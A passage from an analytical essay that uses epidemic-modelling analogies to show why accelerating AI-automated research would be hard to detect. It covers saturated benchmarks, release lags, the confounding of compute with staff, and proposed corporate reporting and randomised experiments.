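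Dividing by the share reported so far doesn't make sense for capability, because the state of the art is a maximum, not a total. If 10% of cases are missing, the case count is 10% too low, but a single unreleased model can account for all the progress of the past six months. Some research methods never become public, like infections that nobody tests for.

### Saturated and replaced benchmarks

In one benchmark, AI systems try to reproduce the results of published research. Anthropic reports that they succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Once models score close to the maximum, further progress hardly changes their scores. By February 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether its models could work autonomously were saturated in this way. The company then relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, as METR noted in a review of its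 risk report. Nobody can convert the earlier test scores into survey answers, so the two don't form a continuous series.

The remedy is to let old and new measures overlap. If several models take both tests, their paired scores can be used to convert one scale into the other. Burtsev's alternative is to track the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. That cost can keep falling after models succeed every time, although the tasks may become less typical of research.

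Neither approach helps with skills that nobody tests. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmarks for coming up with research ideas or for directing a research programme. They warn that data on such skills may be scarce until shortly before AI research becomes fully automated.

A constant ascertainment rate doesn't change the estimate of R, but a constant error in a capability scale can change the estimate of r. If an index records 1.5 doublings for every true doubling of software quality, the estimate of r is 50% too high. The error cancels only when the analyst measures every link in the feedback loop on the same scale. Cunningham and colleagues define their condition so that the scale doesn't matter, but one estimate they cite combines two studies that used different tasks and model generations.

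### Computing and staff as imported cases

A health department can identify imported cases by asking patients whether they have been abroad, but advances in AI can't be sorted this way because nearly every one depends on both researchers and computers. Analysts usually measure software progress as the part of capability growth that more training compute can't explain. In the simplest version, capability is A × T, where A is software quality and T is training compute, so A is capability divided by T.

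Cunningham and colleagues show how the usual method can go wrong if better algorithms help only on large computers. In their extreme example, capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the amount of computing power. Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. Researchers then find algorithms ten times as good, but capability stays the same because the computers are too small for the new algorithms to help. A year later, the company has ten times as much computing power, and capability rises a hundredfold. The usual method attributes a tenfold software improvement to the year computing power grew, although the researchers made that improvement a year earlier.

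The example is extreme, but they cite estimates that algorithms for the main stage of training improved 1.5-fold a year on small computers and 2.5-fold a year on the largest. They also give a more optimistic explanation. Companies may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. If computing power stopped growing, researchers might find better ways to use what they had, but data from a period of rapid growth in computing power can't show whether they would.

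Some growth is partly feedback and partly imported. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The company may have run the agents more because they had become more useful, which is feedback, but it also had more chips to run them on.

### An illustration of the delay

In Chan and colleagues' example, AI research becomes fully automated today. Software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76.3% as long as the one before. The table compares this with constant progress to illustrate the measurement problem, and is not a forecast.

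| Doublings completed | Constant progress, months | Accelerating progress, months | Difference, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 7.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 13.5 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 18.0 | 12.6 | 5.4 |

If an analyst can date each doubling with a standard error of two months, they need a difference of 1.645 × 2, or 3.3, months to be 95% sure that progress is accelerating. The third doubling falls just short of this threshold. The fourth exceeds it, but by then progress is almost three times as fast as at the start.

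Now suppose the laboratory releases each improvement three months after first using it. The public sees the fourth doubling after 15.6 months. By then, the laboratory has completed six doublings, and its progress is about 5.5 times as fast as at the start.

These figures assume that the analyst knows the original pace exactly. Otherwise, it has to be estimated by comparing the first two doublings, which took 7.9 months, with the next two, which took 4.6. The difference of 3.3 months depends on three uncertain dates and has a standard error of 4.9 months, so four doublings would be far too few to detect the change in pace.

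A constant release lag delays the discovery without changing the difference, but a changing lag can hide an acceleration or create a false one. If the lag grew from 3 months at the first doubling to 4.1, 6.0 and 8.4 months at the next three, the accelerating laboratory would appear to make constant progress. If a laboratory making constant progress had a lag 1.1, 3.0 and 5.4 months shorter at those three doublings than at the first, it would appear to accelerate exactly as in the table.

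### Why the Poisson limit doesn't apply

Parag and Donnelly could calculate how long a change in R must stay hidden because the size of a count indicates how much it varies by chance. Capability scores lack this property, since multiplying every score by ten would leave the trend just as uncertain.

The analyst has to estimate the random variation from few data points. Whitfill and Wu had 27 yearly observations from four companies. These companies also learn from each other and use the same tests, so their results are not independent. A discovery such as reasoning models can raise all their scores within months, much as one superspreading event can dominate an estimate of R.

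The measured pace of progress on Anthropic's capability index can depend heavily on two scores. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from the company's graph that Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 153 points in February 2026 and Mythos Preview about 161 two months later. That is a pace of about 48 points a year, compared with 15.7 before. If each score had a standard error of two points, the pace would have a standard error of about 17 points a year, which is larger than the earlier pace.

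Companies have large counts of some things, such as lines of code, but the value of each unit changes. Kwa suggests several reasons why Anthropic's rise in code might overstate the gain in research. AI may write more than twice as much code as a person would for the same function. It may also speed up the writing of low-stakes code more than 20-fold, and that code may be only 5–20% as valuable as ordinary code. Some researchers may enjoy producing code with AI. More precise line counts would not resolve these problems, so Kwa wants companies to measure code in ways that relate it to research.

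### Feedback hidden in an average

An index that combines many skills can hide fast progress in one of them. Suppose an index averages ten skills, each improving by 10 points a year. Feedback then starts to speed up progress in one skill, optimising code, and its rate of improvement grows by half every six months.

| Points per year | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
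| Optimising code | 10 | 15 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
| Each other skill | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Index | 10 | 10.5 | 11.3 | 12.4 |

After 18 months, the skill is improving more than three times as fast as before, but the index is improving only 24% faster. An analyst could easily mistake this small increase for random variation. Averaging over laboratories can likewise hide a feedback loop that is strong in one company and weak in the rest.

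Looking at each skill separately would reveal the change sooner, but would also produce more false alarms, as with the 20 districts in the epidemic example. A real acceleration in one skill may also be short-lived. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a program that runs at 50% efficiency, which can at most double. Studying each laboratory separately is not enough either, because some of the feedback may pass through competitors.

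### Whether observation can reveal r

Suppose that a company's staff doubles once a year, while its computing power and software quality each double twice a year. Let r be the number of software doublings that come from doubling staff alone, and s the number from doubling computing alone. The data then require only that

r + 2s = 2

This growth fits r = 2 with s = 0, r = 0.4 with s = 0.8, and r = 0 with s = 1. If AI took over all the research and computing stopped growing, progress would accelerate if r is 2 and slow down if r is 0.4. Ten more years of the same growth would not show which value is right, just as more case data can't separate R from a changing ascertainment rate.

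Even when the analyst knows all the inputs, dividing software growth by growth in research effort has another weakness. Cunningham and colleagues explain that this gives the return to research only while the pace of progress is constant. In general, the pace itself grows at the rate

λ × growth rate of effort − β × growth rate of software

Suppose λ is 1.4, β is 1, and effort and software both grow at 1 per year. The pace is then rising at 0.4 per year. Dividing software's growth rate by effort's gives an estimate of 1.0 for r, but its true value is 1.4. The estimate is therefore too low when progress is accelerating, which is when an accurate figure would matter most.

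Analysts need a period in which computing and staff changed separately. A safety restriction at OpenAI provides little evidence of how less computing would affect research, because total computing hardly changed, according to OpenAI. On 7 August 2026, the company limited work on its Astra model to more secure computer systems. In the following week, the computing used for Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall.

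People who disagree about AI progress can also interpret the same evidence differently. In Toner and colleagues' workshop, those who expected rapid progress saw an AI system's trouble with a mouse and keyboard as a software problem that would soon disappear. Those who expected slow progress thought the tasks AI had already automated were unusually easy to describe and check. The workshop report concludes that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, even with new data.

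There is a stronger case for using these methods to learn whether today's feedback loop is above or below one. Unlike estimating r, this doesn't require a guess about research without people. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would become self-sustaining if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 said AI made them about four times as productive. If the 16-point gain accounted for all of that, each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably much too high, so the true effect per point should be even further below the threshold.

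But 9% is an average over 16 points, so, like an estimate from a long window in EpiEstim, it can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added 3% each and the last eight 15% each, productivity would also have risen nearly fourfold, but the loop would already have reached the threshold. A survey repeated with each new model could help distinguish this pattern from a steady 9% per point.

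### Reporting and measurement

Chan and colleagues, who include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to send standardised reports to governments and independent auditors. The reports would cover how much of the research AI does, how fast algorithms are improving, and how far computing, data and long training runs limit progress. Existing reporting laws either don't adequately cover AI that companies use internally or don't specify what to report. OpenAI also supports requiring companies to track their progress publicly.

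These reports would help most with the problem of unreleased models. In the illustration, they could remove the three-month release lag, but not the 12.6 months it took to distinguish the acceleration from measurement error. Regulators would also need to decide what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a precise definition.

Cunningham and colleagues list the data they want in more detail. They most want to know how fast algorithms are improving inside companies, how much AI contributes to research, and how companies divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labour. They found no public data on spending on AI labour. This data matters because, if a company spends efficiently, an input's share of spending (as a fraction) equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the company uses 1% more of that input.

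AI labour's share of research spending, S, could provide a simple warning sign. Cited estimates suggest that one more point on the capabilities index is worth as much as roughly 15–30% more AI labour, so a point raises research effort by 15–30% multiplied by S. Even at the top of that range, reaching the 15% threshold would require S to be at least a half. However, the 15–30% figure relies on a 2023 study of older models. The calculation also assumes that companies divide their spending efficiently, and a company that has just expanded its use of coding agents 100-fold may not yet do so.

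The wish list also includes a cheap survey asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If they answered 25%, 60% and 100%, the answers would fit a simple model in which labour has a weight of about one-third and computing about two-thirds, because 1.25 × 1.6 = 2. If they expected almost nothing from doubling either one alone, computing would be a severe bottleneck. The answers would still be opinions, and the effect of doubling staff is weak evidence of what a hundredfold increase would do.

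Burtsev's list comes closest to the inputs of an epidemic model. It includes the length of the development cycle, the share of potential gains that reach later models, the effect of better AI on research productivity, how quickly research gets harder, and how much laboratories gain from each other. A company could obtain the first two from its own records. It could measure how quickly research gets harder by giving one older model the same budget every six months and seeing how much the model improves the latest software. Measuring the gains between laboratories would require rivals to share data.

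### Experiments

Redwood Research thinks better measurement of AI's effect on productivity is hard but doable. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of the benefit from more capable models. A company could give half its researchers a new model and the other half the previous one. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the trial would test whether it makes researchers 15% more productive.

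Such a small difference is hard to measure. Suppose researchers' output typically varies by about 50% from person to person. A trial would then need about 470 people in each group to have just a 50% chance of telling a 15% gain from a 9% gain with 95% certainty. If the models were five points apart, about 19 people in each group would be enough, but the result would average over those five points, so it would be slower to reveal a recent change.

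Ho and Whitfill argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress on this question, because little more can be learned from existing data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many useful improvements each researcher finds. Randomisation would break the link between staff and computing that makes r and s inseparable in company data. They also suggest controlled tests of how much software progress comes from better training data.

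Experiments with human researchers are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI agents instead. In an early example they describe, METR gave agents a budget to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. This suggests that the benefit of spending more on AI labour soon becomes small on this kind of task, although the agents' results came from a single run.

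Small experiments may also be a poor guide to large models. Ho and Whitfill therefore want to test how often algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. If most do, a shortage of computing power would hold automated researchers back less. Testing this fully would require training runs as large as those for the most advanced models, which few organisations can afford.
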